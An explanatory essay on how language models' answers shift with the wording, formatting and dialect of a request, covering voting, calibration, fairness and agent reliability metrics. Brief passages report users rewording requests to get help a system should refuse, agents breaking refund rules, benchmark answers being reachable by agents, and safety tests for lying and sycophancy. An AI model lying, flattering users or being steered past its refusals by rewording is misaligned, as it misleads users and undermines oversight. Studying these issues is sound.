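Canonicalisation has two further limits. No procedure can always tell whether two logical formulas are equivalent, so no program can reduce all equivalent formulas to the same standard form. Many requests, such as how to break bad news to a colleague, also have no accepted formal version that a program could run to get the answer.

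### Voting over several wordings

Voting leaves the model unchanged, puts the question to it in several wordings and returns the most common answer. Suppose each of five wordings independently has a chance p of getting the right answer. The probability that at least three are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 80%, the three terms are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 94%.

| Chance of a right answer in each wording | Chance that a majority of five is right |
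|---|---|
| 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% |

Voting across several wordings of a question makes a model more likely to give whichever answer it already favours. This improves accuracy on questions the model usually gets right, and reduces it on questions the model usually gets wrong if the wrong answers coincide. When the wrong answers differ, the right one can win with less than half the votes. For example, if five wordings give 150, 150, 135, 140 and 165, the correct answer of 150 wins with two votes.

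A model's answers to different wordings of a question are not independent. If it doesn't know how to solve a problem, it will usually fail in every wording. If a model always answers half of the questions correctly and has a 60% chance on each wording of the rest, its average accuracy is 80%, as in the first row of the table. Voting would raise its accuracy on the uncertain half only to 68%, and its overall accuracy to 84%, instead of the 94% it would reach if its answers were independent.

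In tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was right in 89.7% of its attempts at the GSM8K school problems, averaged over about nine wordings. If its errors had been independent, a majority vote across the wordings would have been right on 99.9% of the problems, but it was right on only 93.6%. This was no better than the original wording alone, which scored 94.0%. Voting beat the average wording by 2 to 5 points for all 13 models, but it beat the original only for GPT-3.5.

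Majority voting tended to lower the score where models usually failed, as the calculation predicts. On the hard factual questions in SimpleQA, GPT-4o averaged 17.4% across the different wordings but scored 16.3% by majority vote.

Voting can also lower accuracy if rewording makes a good question worse. Yao and colleagues started with the model trained only on ordered puzzles, had it rewrite each new puzzle eight times, and took a vote among its answers. Accuracy on reversed puzzles rose from 37.8% to 62.6%, but accuracy on puzzles already in the best order fell from 77.6% to 64.6% because the rewriting disturbed that order.

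Changing only the format avoids that problem. Seleznyov and colleagues took a majority vote across formats on ten of their tasks. This cut GPT-4.1's average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8, and left accuracy almost unchanged. Voting is also one of the few methods outsiders can use with a commercial model, since it requires only the model's replies. It takes one run of the model per vote.

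Faghih and colleagues also tried self-paraphrasing, an alternative that needs less computation. The model writes several versions of the question, then gives a single answer based on all of them. They tested it on a subset of SimpleQA. The table shows the results for four of the seven models as percentages, first with the original prompt and then with self-paraphrasing.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of questions attempted |
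|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 | 44 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 | 45 → 49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 | 19 → 15 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 | 5 → 5 |

The paper counts this as an improvement for six of the seven models because their share of right answers rose, but their share of wrong answers rose too. GPT-3.5 gained about 3 right answers per 100 questions and almost 29 wrong ones, mainly because it declined far less often. That is worse for anyone who would prefer "I don't know" to a false answer. Only GPT-4.1 gained more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4o, the one model not counted as improved, became more cautious and was right more often when it answered.

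### Correcting the scores and reasoning step by step

Seleznyov and colleagues compared these methods with ways of adjusting a model's probabilities. The most successful was batch calibration, which works only when the answer must be one of a fixed set of labels. For each label y and input x, it computes

log p(y | x) − the average of log p(y | x) over a batch of inputs

and chooses the label with the highest result. Suppose a program sorts messages into complaints and others, and a heading in capitals adds 1 to the score for "complaint" on every message. The average for that label also rises by 1, so the subtraction removes the effect completely. If the heading affects some messages more than others, part of the effect remains.

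The table shows how the methods compared with a plain prompt that contained two worked examples.

| Method | Models with a significantly smaller spread, out of 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 | Higher for all eight |
| Averaging the probabilities over several formats | 4 | Lower |
| Extra training on varied formats | 1 | Much higher |

Averaging probabilities across formats worked less well when the model did very badly in one of them, because a single extreme value can shift an average. A majority vote gives each format only one vote, which may be why it did not lower the two commercial models' accuracy.

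Batch calibration assumes that the labels are about equally common. If 90% of the messages are complaints, a high average score for "complaint" is correct, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the wrong label. When the researchers made the most common label 90% of each dataset, batch calibration's performance fell more than any other method's. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal.

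Another option is to have the model reason step by step before it answers, so that it can restate a garbled question and work from the cleaner version. Faghih and colleagues found that long reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases, although many of their answers still changed.

Romanou and colleagues tested whether written reasoning protects Claude Opus 4.5 against the three most damaging changes to the text (typos, missing small words and extra spaces). The changes lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning and 2.38 points with it, so reasoning removed only about 15% of the loss. Reasoning did more for accuracy in general, correcting answers more than twice as often as it introduced errors. An AI judge also rated the reasoning itself as worse when the text was damaged, so a model that misreads a word at the start may go on to reason carefully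 about the wrong question.

The effect is uncertain because the 0.41-point difference is small and comes from one model. The difference also concerns heavily damaged text, not ordinary paraphrase.

### When a system ignores too much

All these methods aim to make a system ignore some kind of variation, and each can make it ignore differences that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues studied image classifiers trained to give the same answer for every picture within a set distance of the original. They made changes that stayed within that distance but turned one digit into another to human judges. The classifiers kept their original answers, including some that came with a mathematical proof of robustness. The proofs were valid, but they guaranteed that the answer would stay the same even when the digit had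 changed. If a picture of a 3 lies within the set distance of a picture of an 8, a classifier that must give both the same answer will get one of them wrong.

Language models can also ignore changes that matter, even without special training for invariance. Besides reversing key words in programming exercises, Ismailov and Asanova deleted more and more of the text while keeping the name of the required function. They report that with 90% of the prompt gone, the models' programs still passed the original tests about 85% of the time. The deletion may have been smaller, because they describe in the methods section removing a tenth of the remaining text at each of ten steps, which would leave about 35% of it.

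Passing those tests was not necessarily a fault either. The exercises came from LeetCode, a popular site for programming practice, and a descriptive function name may be enough to identify one. When most of a request is missing, it is sensible to guess that the user means the familiar exercise, although a careful assistant might ask first. Reversing a word is different, because the request is complete and describes a different task.

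The function name helped the models recover from missing words, but it also led them to overlook words that mattered. When the researchers replaced it with a neutral name, the median pass rate on the heavily shortened prompts fell from over 85% to 65%. On the exercises with reversed words, the neutral name made the models less likely to overlook the change and solve the original task.

Reasoning did not help the models notice the change. After a key word was reversed, the reasoning models solved the original task slightly more often than the ordinary versions did, though the difference could be chance. When the researchers replaced common words with obscure technical terms, the reasoning models were 4 points more likely to return the original solution, which is unlikely to be chance. Their written explanations often changed substantially while their code still solved the original problem.

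Training and testing therefore need both harmless edits, which should leave the answer the same, and meaningful edits, which should change it. Contrastive training tries to teach both responses, but in Sadrieh and Štefánik's experiments, what the systems learned did not carry over to new prompts. In testing, a system should receive credit only if it responds correctly to both the harmless and the meaningful edit in a pair.

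### What can be guaranteed

Exact guarantees are possible when engineers can list the changes in advance. A program can remove extra spaces, average over all 24 orders of four options or run the same code on the same numbers, and they can prove that the result does not depend on the change. The guarantee covers only the listed changes, and it is harmful when one of those changes matters to the task. For example, a system that corrects spelling before reading a prompt cannot tell a user that "totl" is a mistake.

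The available guarantees for paraphrase are statistical. Suppose testers draw 300 requests at random from real messages, have people reword them and find that the answer never wrongly changes. They can then be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in at least 95 of 100 such tests. The estimate holds for the model they tested and for requests and rewordings like those in the sample. It is weak evidence about how the model handles an unusual dialect or a new kind of task, and no evidence about how it handles an attacker who searches for a wording that fails.

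## Should AI systems be held to a higher standard than people?

A higher standard would require an AI system to change its answers less than a competent person would when only the presentation of a task changes. The case for it rests on four claims: inconsistency is a kind of error, copies of a system share its faults, nobody should get a worse answer because of their spelling or dialect, and machines are easier than people to test and to exploit. These claims support somewhat different standards, and the one about copies can even count against keeping answers the same across presentations.

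### Inconsistency as error

Suppose a system estimates repair costs, and its estimate depends on how the customer words the request. Half the wordings lead to an estimate that is £7 too high, and the other half to one that is £1 too low. The average estimate is £3 too high, which is the system's bias. Each estimate lies £4 from that average, which is its noise. The mean squared error, a common measure that gives large errors extra weight, is (7² + 1²)/2 = 25. In an interview that Nesterak published as *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives the general rule:

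mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here the rule gives 3² + 4² = 25. It holds because each error is the bias plus a deviation from the average. Squaring that sum gives the bias squared, the deviation squared and twice their product. The deviations average zero, so the products do too.

A system that always gave the average estimate would be £3 too high every time, which would cut the mean squared error from 25 to 9. Engineers could make this improvement without knowing the true cost of any repair.

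The improvement comes from averaging, and consistency alone does not guarantee it. If the engineers picked one of the two old estimates at random and made the system repeat it for every wording, the estimate would always be £7 too high or always be £1 too low, and the expected squared error would still be 25.

### Formulas that outperform the experts they imitate

Psychologists have measured how much accuracy experts lose through inconsistency. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based on each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. These formulas used no information about the patients' actual diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 predicted the diagnoses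 better than the psychologists whose ratings they were based on.

The typical correlation with the diagnoses rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised it to 0.35.

Goldberg's explanation was that a formula keeps an expert's strategy but removes the effects of boredom, fatigue and distraction. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this by comparing such formulas with others whose weights were random or equal. The random and equal weights kept only the direction of each score's effect, such as whether a higher test score predicts better grades. The table shows the average correlations with the true outcomes.

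| What they predicted | People | Formulas imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later staff ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

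Random weights did about as well as the imitations or better, so the experts' own weights added little. Applying almost any sensible weights consistently was enough to beat the experts. The experts still mattered, because someone had to choose the scores and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of noise, since a weighted sum also ignores any special combinations of scores that the experts may have considered.

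Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than formulas built to imitate them (74% correct versus 72%). When Goldberg rescaled the financial data, most of the formulas beat the officers.

A language model whose answer changes with the wording resembles the psychologists more than the formulas, which suggests that it would also benefit from consistency. But these studies used graded predictions, and the argument is weaker for yes-or-no answers. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and a system gives it for 40% of wordings. If engineers make the system always give its most common answer, "no," its error rate on that question rises from 60% to 100%.

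The error rule still holds here. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the system's average answer is 0.4. The bias squared is 0.36 and the noise squared is 0.24, which add up to 0.60. To remove the noise without changing the bias, the system would have to answer 0.4, which is neither "yes" nor "no". It could instead report a 40% probability, and would then gain from averaging as the cost estimator did.

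As with voting, consistency helps only on questions that the system usually gets right. Suppose it has a 90% chance of answering each of 80 questions correctly, however they are worded, but only a 30% chance on each of another 20. It will make about 22 errors. If it always gives its usual answer, it will make 20, all on the second group of questions. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception, a formula that imitates them will keep it. Requiring AI systems to be consistent is therefore worth little unless they are also required to be accurate.

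### When copies share a fault

One model can handle thousands of cases at once, so one fault can affect all of them. Suppose 1,000 people each judge one case, and each has an independent 5% chance of making a mistake. They will make 50 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. Now suppose one system judges all 1,000 cases, and there is a 5% chance that a single fault makes every judgement wrong. The average is still 50, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 218.

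Most real systems fall between these extremes. If the correlation between any two mistakes is ρ, the variance in the number of mistakes is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 999ρ). A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 7 to 23, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 69.

Larger swings in the number of mistakes do extra harm when the mistakes overwhelm the people who have to correct them. They do no extra harm if each mistake is equally harmful however many others occur. A city's clinics could absorb 50 patients whom a system wrongly sent to them on one day, but perhaps not 1,000. However, people are more likely to notice 1,000 identical mistakes than 50 scattered ones, and a single repair can fix all 1,000.

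The contrast with people is also smaller than the calculation implies, because people share faults too. In Landy and Goldstone's study, misleading spacing pushed 43 of 44 participants towards the same mistake.

Invariance can make shared faults worse. Suppose 1,000 customers ask the same question in their own words, and each wording has an independent 5% chance of producing a wrong answer. About 50 customers will be misled. A perfectly invariant system would mislead either all 1,000 or none. If its chance of being wrong were still 5%, the standard deviation of the number misled would rise from 7 to 218, because differences in wording would no longer keep the errors independent, as differences among human advisers do. If the system instead gave everyone the answer it had given to most wordings, it would mislead nobody on this question, but everybody on a question where most wordings fail.

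The claim about copies therefore supports reducing faults, but it supports invariance only where tasks share the same presentation. If a company's web form puts the same heading on all 1,000 messages and that heading triggers a fault, the fault may affect every customer, however they word their messages. Robustness to headings, templates and file formats removes this kind of shared fault.

Using models from several companies might restore some variety, but it is unclear how much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The correlations could be this high even if the models shared no faults, because each error is calculated as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two forecasters knew nothing and chose their probabilities independently,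 with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 when half the events happened.

Such claims generally depend on the choice of baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that the estimated agreement between models can almost disappear, depending on how much agreement the analyst would expect from independent models and which models and questions the analyst includes.

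Theory still gives a reason to want some variety among evaluators. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would. For example, if one employer's program wrongly rejects a good applicant, the applicant can apply elsewhere, but this won't help if every employer uses the same program.

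### Worse answers for spelling and dialect

Sensitivity to presentation can be unfair even when it doesn't change average accuracy, because the same people may be disadvantaged each time. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT tested this in *The Medium is the Message* (2025). They took about 200 medical questions from a set about cancer patients and from Reddit, and altered them in nine ways. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, answered each version three times. One of the four, Llama 3 8B, then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinic or have a test.

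The table shows how often the advice about managing at home changed, and how often it wrongly changed to managing at home when clinicians had said the patient needed more care. The figures are averages over the four models, in percentage points above the rerun baseline.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
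| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain language ("maybe", "sort of") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the results, because the researchers subtracted the change between reruns. The larger effect of colourful language also doesn't look like a sensible response to a change in meaning. Words such as "really" might make symptoms sound worse, but that would be a reason to advise more care, not less.

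The effect of typos is the least certain, since they did not clearly increase the rate at which models wrongly stopped advising a clinic visit or a test. Overall accuracy didn't change either, so the altered messages must also have led to some better advice. Better advice for others doesn't help a patient whom the system wrongly tells to stay at home, and missing a serious illness usually does more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

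In a separate test on 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, the models' diagnoses became about 7% less accurate after almost any change, from using capital letters to swapping the patient's gender. Because such different changes were followed by similar losses, something common to all the altered runs may have contributed.

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a program to rewrite test questions using the grammar of six varieties of English. In African American English, for example, "She is always studying" became "She always be studying". Across three tests, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower in African American English than in standard American English, and 1.6 to 3.1 points lower in Singaporean English.

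The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 20%, counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so the score could not rise. By this measure, the small model Gemma 2B lost 21.6 points on MMLU in Singaporean English. But its accuracy on all the rewritten questions was 34.1%, the same as in standard English. That is not far above the 25% it could get by guessing, and many of its answers probably changed from right to wrong and many others from wrong to right.

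Accuracy could fall further with real speakers. Pan and colleagues cite research in which questions rewritten by speakers of African American English lowered accuracy more than machine-made versions did. Newer models may recognise the dialect. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) had models identify its features in real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning scored 0.91 out of 1, but they did not test whether it answers questions equally well in both varieties.

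Doctors and teachers also have a duty not to give worse help to people who misspell words, so holding AI systems to that duty is not a higher standard. Both should treat people fairly, and human bias does not excuse bias in a machine. A practical objection is that developers could close the gap by making answers to standard English worse. Sadrieh and Štefánik saw something similar when they narrowed the gap between templates mainly by lowering the best score. A sensible rule would therefore set a minimum accuracy for each group of users as well as limit the difference between groups.

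### Easier to test and easier to exploit

A tester can put a question to a model in 5,000 wordings overnight, which nobody can do with a nurse. Developers can therefore find faults in a model that would go unnoticed in a person, and it is reasonable to blame them more for a fault they could easily have found and fixed.

Users can search in the same way. Suppose a system wrongly approves 5% of the wordings of a certain insurance claim. Someone who tries 20 independent wordings has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.95²⁰), and someone who tries 50 has a 92% chance. This favors people with the time and skill to keep rewording. People can also reword requests to get help that a system should refuse.

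A company could limit the number of attempts instead of making the system more robust. This works for an insurance office, where the clerk would notice the twentieth version of a claim. It works less well for a widely available model, because an applicant could practise on one copy and then send the successful wording to another, whereas wording that persuades one human clerk may not persuade the next.

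Because AI systems are easy to test, holding them to a higher standard than people is feasible for faults that tests can find, but not every such fault is necessarily worth fixing.

### Comparing total error with the person replaced

The main argument for holding AI systems to the same standard as people, or a lower one, is that a person choosing between a machine and a human expert should care about total error. Suppose the expert has a bias of 3 and noise of 4, which gives a mean squared error of 3² + 4² = 25. A system with a bias of 1 and noise of 4.5 is less consistent, but its mean squared error is 1² + 4.5² = 21.25. Rejecting it for inconsistency would leave users with worse estimates.

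People sometimes reject a more accurate method because its mistakes look foolish. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital that stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though the formula had done better than clinicians in studies.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing machines with the people they might replace. The researchers gave altered medical cases to four models and 36 medical students, and asked both whether each patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic or needed tests. They report that changes in gender and style affected the models more, while machine-written conversations and summaries affected the students more. If so, AI summaries of notes may sway a hospital's doctors even if the doctors make every decision themselves.

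The finding about gender and style is less certain than it looks. The researchers measured stability by mutual information, which is higher when the answers to the original cases reveal more about the answers to the altered ones. But this measure is low when nearly all the answers are the same, and the models almost never advised patients to manage at home. A model that gave this advice in 2% of cases and never changed its answer would score about 0.10. People who gave it in 40% of cases and changed their answers in 20% would score about 0.18, although they were far less stable.

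Comparing total error also leaves out who is harmed by the errors and whether they happen all at once. A system could have a lower total error than a nurse and still fail mostly on messages in one dialect. A clinic might reasonably use such a system while its developers fix the fault, if the patients it serves badly can reach a nurse. Total error is the better basis for deciding whether to use a system now, and a higher standard can help its developers decide what to improve next.

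### Context and cost

Tone and wording can carry information, as the studies of framing showed. A patient who writes "I think I might have a temperature" is less certain than one who writes "I have a temperature", and a good doctor might ask the first to use a thermometer. Requiring a system to ignore such differences would make it worse. Some variety is also harmless or useful. Kahneman defines noise as "unwanted variability" and says nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical.

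Advocates of a higher standard can accept this, since the standard applies only to incidental differences in how a task is presented. But a system must distinguish those differences from ones that matter, and it can err by ignoring too much or too little.

Robustness also costs money. Voting over several wordings multiplies the number of runs, yet GPT-4.1 did just as well on school mathematics problems with the original wording. The same money might have paid for a better model. But the cost varies widely with the kind of change. Removing extra spaces takes almost no computing, so cost is a poor excuse for letting them change a system's medical advice. Cost is a better reason not to demand perfect consistency across paraphrases, which no known method can provide.

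### What users expect

People decide when to use a system partly by generalising from what they have seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) collected data on these generalisations and found them predictable. They also report that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one on the tasks people choose to give it.

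Suppose users trust a weak model with only 20 easy tasks, and it gets 19 right. A stronger model gets all 20 right, as well as some harder ones, so users trust it with 80 tasks, and it gets 72 right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 10, the weak model scores 19 − 10 = 9, while the stronger one scores 72 − 80 = −8.

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from one question to another, but something similar may happen with wording. A user who sees a system cope with a badly misspelt message may assume that it can also cope with sentences in an unusual order, as most people could. If it can't, making it more tolerant of misspellings could lead the user to rely on it where it fails.

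This is a reason to make systems robust at least wherever people are, because users are likely to assume they are. It gives less support to making them more robust than people. Someone who sees a smudged digit expects that others might misread it, and will probably check. Still, users can learn how a system differs from a person, and a system that handled every incidental change correctly would be the easiest to predict.

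### Which tasks need which standard

The arguments support a higher standard for AI systems where the right answer is fixed, mistakes have serious consequences, or the way a task is presented is closely tied to who the user is. They support the same standard or a lower one where wording carries useful information or varied answers do no harm.

| Task | Standard for incidental changes | Main reason |
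|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and formal logic | Higher than people | There is one right answer, and the wording is no evidence about it |
| Deciding benefit or insurance claims | Higher than people | Applicants can search for a favourable wording |
| Advising patients whether to seek care | Higher than people for spelling, dialect and format | Mistakes are costly and may fall on the same groups |
| Reading damaged or ambiguous text | Similar to a careful person | Asking what the writer meant is often better than guessing |
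| Personal advice | Similar to a good adviser | Tone and wording may show what the person wants |
| First drafts that a person will check | Lower is acceptable | The checker can correct mistakes, so cost matters more |
| Suggesting names or story ideas | Lower is acceptable | Users may want variety |

A single message can involve more than one of these tasks. If someone writes frantically in capitals about chest pain, the system may reasonably give a calmer and shorter reply than it would to a measured message. But the symptoms should determine whether it tells the person to call an ambulance.

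## What does sensitivity to presentation imply for reliability?

A benchmark score usually comes from asking a system each question once, in one wording. The score is a fair estimate of average capability, because rewording rarely moves the average by more than a few points. But a user asks a particular question in a particular wording, and the average doesn't show whether the system will answer that version correctly.

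Suppose three systems each answer 90% of their users' questions correctly. System A always fails on the same tenth of the questions, however users word them. System B gets a random tenth of its attempts wrong. System C always fails for the tenth of users who write in a particular style.

A's users can learn which questions to avoid, and B's users can ask twice and compare the answers. C fails the same users every time, and they may never find out that other people get good answers. On a benchmark written entirely in standard prose, A and B would score 90% and C would score 100%.

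### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure such differences for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a booking database. The researchers, at Princeton University, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers do not treat average performance as proof of reliability. They divide reliability into four parts:

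- **Consistency:** whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions, a data format changes or a tool fails
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and is higher for its successes than for its failures
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, such as a limit on refunds, and how much harm results

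Rerunning an identical prompt tests consistency, while rewording it tests robustness. To measure consistency of outcome, Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times and calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. Using only five runs slightly overstates consistency, since an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 rather than 0.

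The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety stays separate because an average could hide the catastrophic behavior of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%.

Reliability matters separately from accuracy while agents still make mistakes, because an agent that fails on a known set of tasks is much easier to use safely than one that fails on different tasks each time. One objection is that reliability will improve with accuracy anyway, since a system that was always right would also be consistent and robust. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect system but point out that current agents are far from perfect.

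### Rewording an agent's instructions

The study's measure of robustness to rewording is

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases ÷ accuracy on the original wording, 1)

An agent that completes 80% of tasks in the original wording and 72% in the paraphrases scores 0.90. The score is capped at 1, so doing better on the paraphrases than on the original wording does not raise it further.

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that may involve browsing the web or reading files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrased each task five times, with instructions to imitate real users by adding typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments while keeping all the information.

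Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online table of the results, lists prompt robustness scores for 15 agents across the two benchmarks. The scores range from 0.76 to 0.96, with a median of 0.87, and correlate only weakly with accuracy (about 0.12). The most accurate agent completed 80% of tasks and scored 0.90 for robustness, while the most robust agent scored 0.96 and completed 50%.

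The effect of rewording also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 1.00 on the airline tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its score over both benchmarks is 0.95, so it must have scored about 0.90 on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent*, a page of results for the model, lists its GAIA accuracy as 62.8%, so rewording would have lowered that to about 57%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks allow only a few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage from a slight misreading. On an open-ended task, the same misreading can lead the agent to run the wrong web search, and every later step will build on it.

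Some of these losses may not be due to sensitivity. The paper describes a check that removes only formatting debris and very short texts, so some paraphrases may ask for something different from the original. In the paper's example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. One paraphrase begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks about Paris, which gives away two steps of the problem. This makes the task easier, but other paraphrases could just as well have lost a detail.

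The formula has its own weaknesses. It compares two averages, so the earlier ten-question example, in which two flips cancelled out, would get a perfect 1.00. The cap also makes random variation look like sensitivity. If the ratio were randomly 0.95 half the time and 1.05 the other half, the capped scores would average 0.975 instead of 1.00.

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults well but do worse when tasks are reworded. However, the faults were mild. The test program interfered with 20% of tool calls, then retried each up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail about 10% of the time, so only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent, whereas the rewording affected every task.

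The final version of the study also corrected two problems in the first version. The old consistency formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. On GAIA, agents could access the answers, for example in a file stored beside the question or on websites that host the benchmark. After the corrections and with four newer models, the researchers still found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

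### When a task takes many steps

Small failure rates matter more in longer tasks. If each of 20 steps has an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The result changes if failures cluster on certain wordings. Suppose a user's way of writing affects all 20 steps of the task. With nine wordings in ten, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and with the tenth, each step succeeds 59% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 95% (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59%), but the agent now finishes about 74% of its tasks (0.9 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.1 × 0.59²⁰).

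| Where the failures fall | Success per step | Tasks finished | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all wordings | 95% | 36% | Everyone has the same 36% chance |
| Mostly on a tenth of wordings | 95% | 74% | 82% for most wordings, almost 0% for the rest |
| Entirely on a twentieth of wordings | 95% | 95% | 100% for most wordings, 0% for the rest |

More tasks get finished when failures cluster, because one failed step ruins a task and further failures in the same task do no extra damage. But clustering also means that some users can hardly ever get a task done. An operator who looked only at the completion rate would prefer the agent in the last row, even though it never works for one user in twenty.

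The best response to a failure also depends on whether failures are spread evenly or clustered. If they are spread evenly, a second attempt at the whole task raises the chance of success from 36% to 59%. If they cluster, repeating the same message will rarely help the unlucky tenth, but rewording it probably will. Either response requires someone to notice the failure, and an agent's reported confidence is only a weak guide. In Princeton's results, agents report more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure 54% to 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

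Real steps are seldom independent, because an agent may notice an early mistake and correct it, or let it spoil everything that follows. The 36% figure is therefore only an illustration, but it shows why long unsupervised tasks need very low error rates. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that reliability remains a concern in high-stakes autonomous work until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. To finish 99.9% of tasks that have 20 independent steps, an agent would need to get each step right 99.995% of the time.

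### What 30 successes can prove

A tester who tries 30 randomly chosen wordings and sees no failures might conclude that the system is safe to use. If the true failure rate were 10%, however, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. To find the highest failure rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence, the tester solves

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 9.5%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials, which matches the earlier limit of about 1% for 300 clean results. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure among 30 raises the limit from 9.5% to about 15%.

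An agent that passed 30 tests of one step could still fail that step 9.5% of the time. If a task had 20 independent steps, each with that failure rate, the agent would complete all of them only 14% of the time.

The limit covers only wordings like those in the sample, so testing 30 paraphrases by GPT-4o reveals little about how a system handles messages from people writing in a second language. Thirty wordings by three colleagues may provide far fewer than 30 independent trials, because each colleague has habits of phrasing. Thirty wordings of one request test only that request, so testing a whole service requires sampling different requests too.

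### Rewording a safety test

The limits of small samples matter even more in many safety tests, because they look for behaviour that should be rare, such as lying to a user. A system that lied in 0.1% of conversations would pass a test of 30 wordings 97% of the time, but it would still lie in about 1,000 of every million conversations.

There is little evidence about how much rewording changes the results of such tests. A small experiment from 2026 reworded tests of honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy for 14 models. The effects were noisy and varied across models and tests. More capable models were not clearly steadier, and larger changes of tone or framing did not clearly have larger effects than typos. On the sycophancy test, scores for nearly all the models changed more when the prompt was reworded than when the original was repeated. This was less clear on the other two tests.

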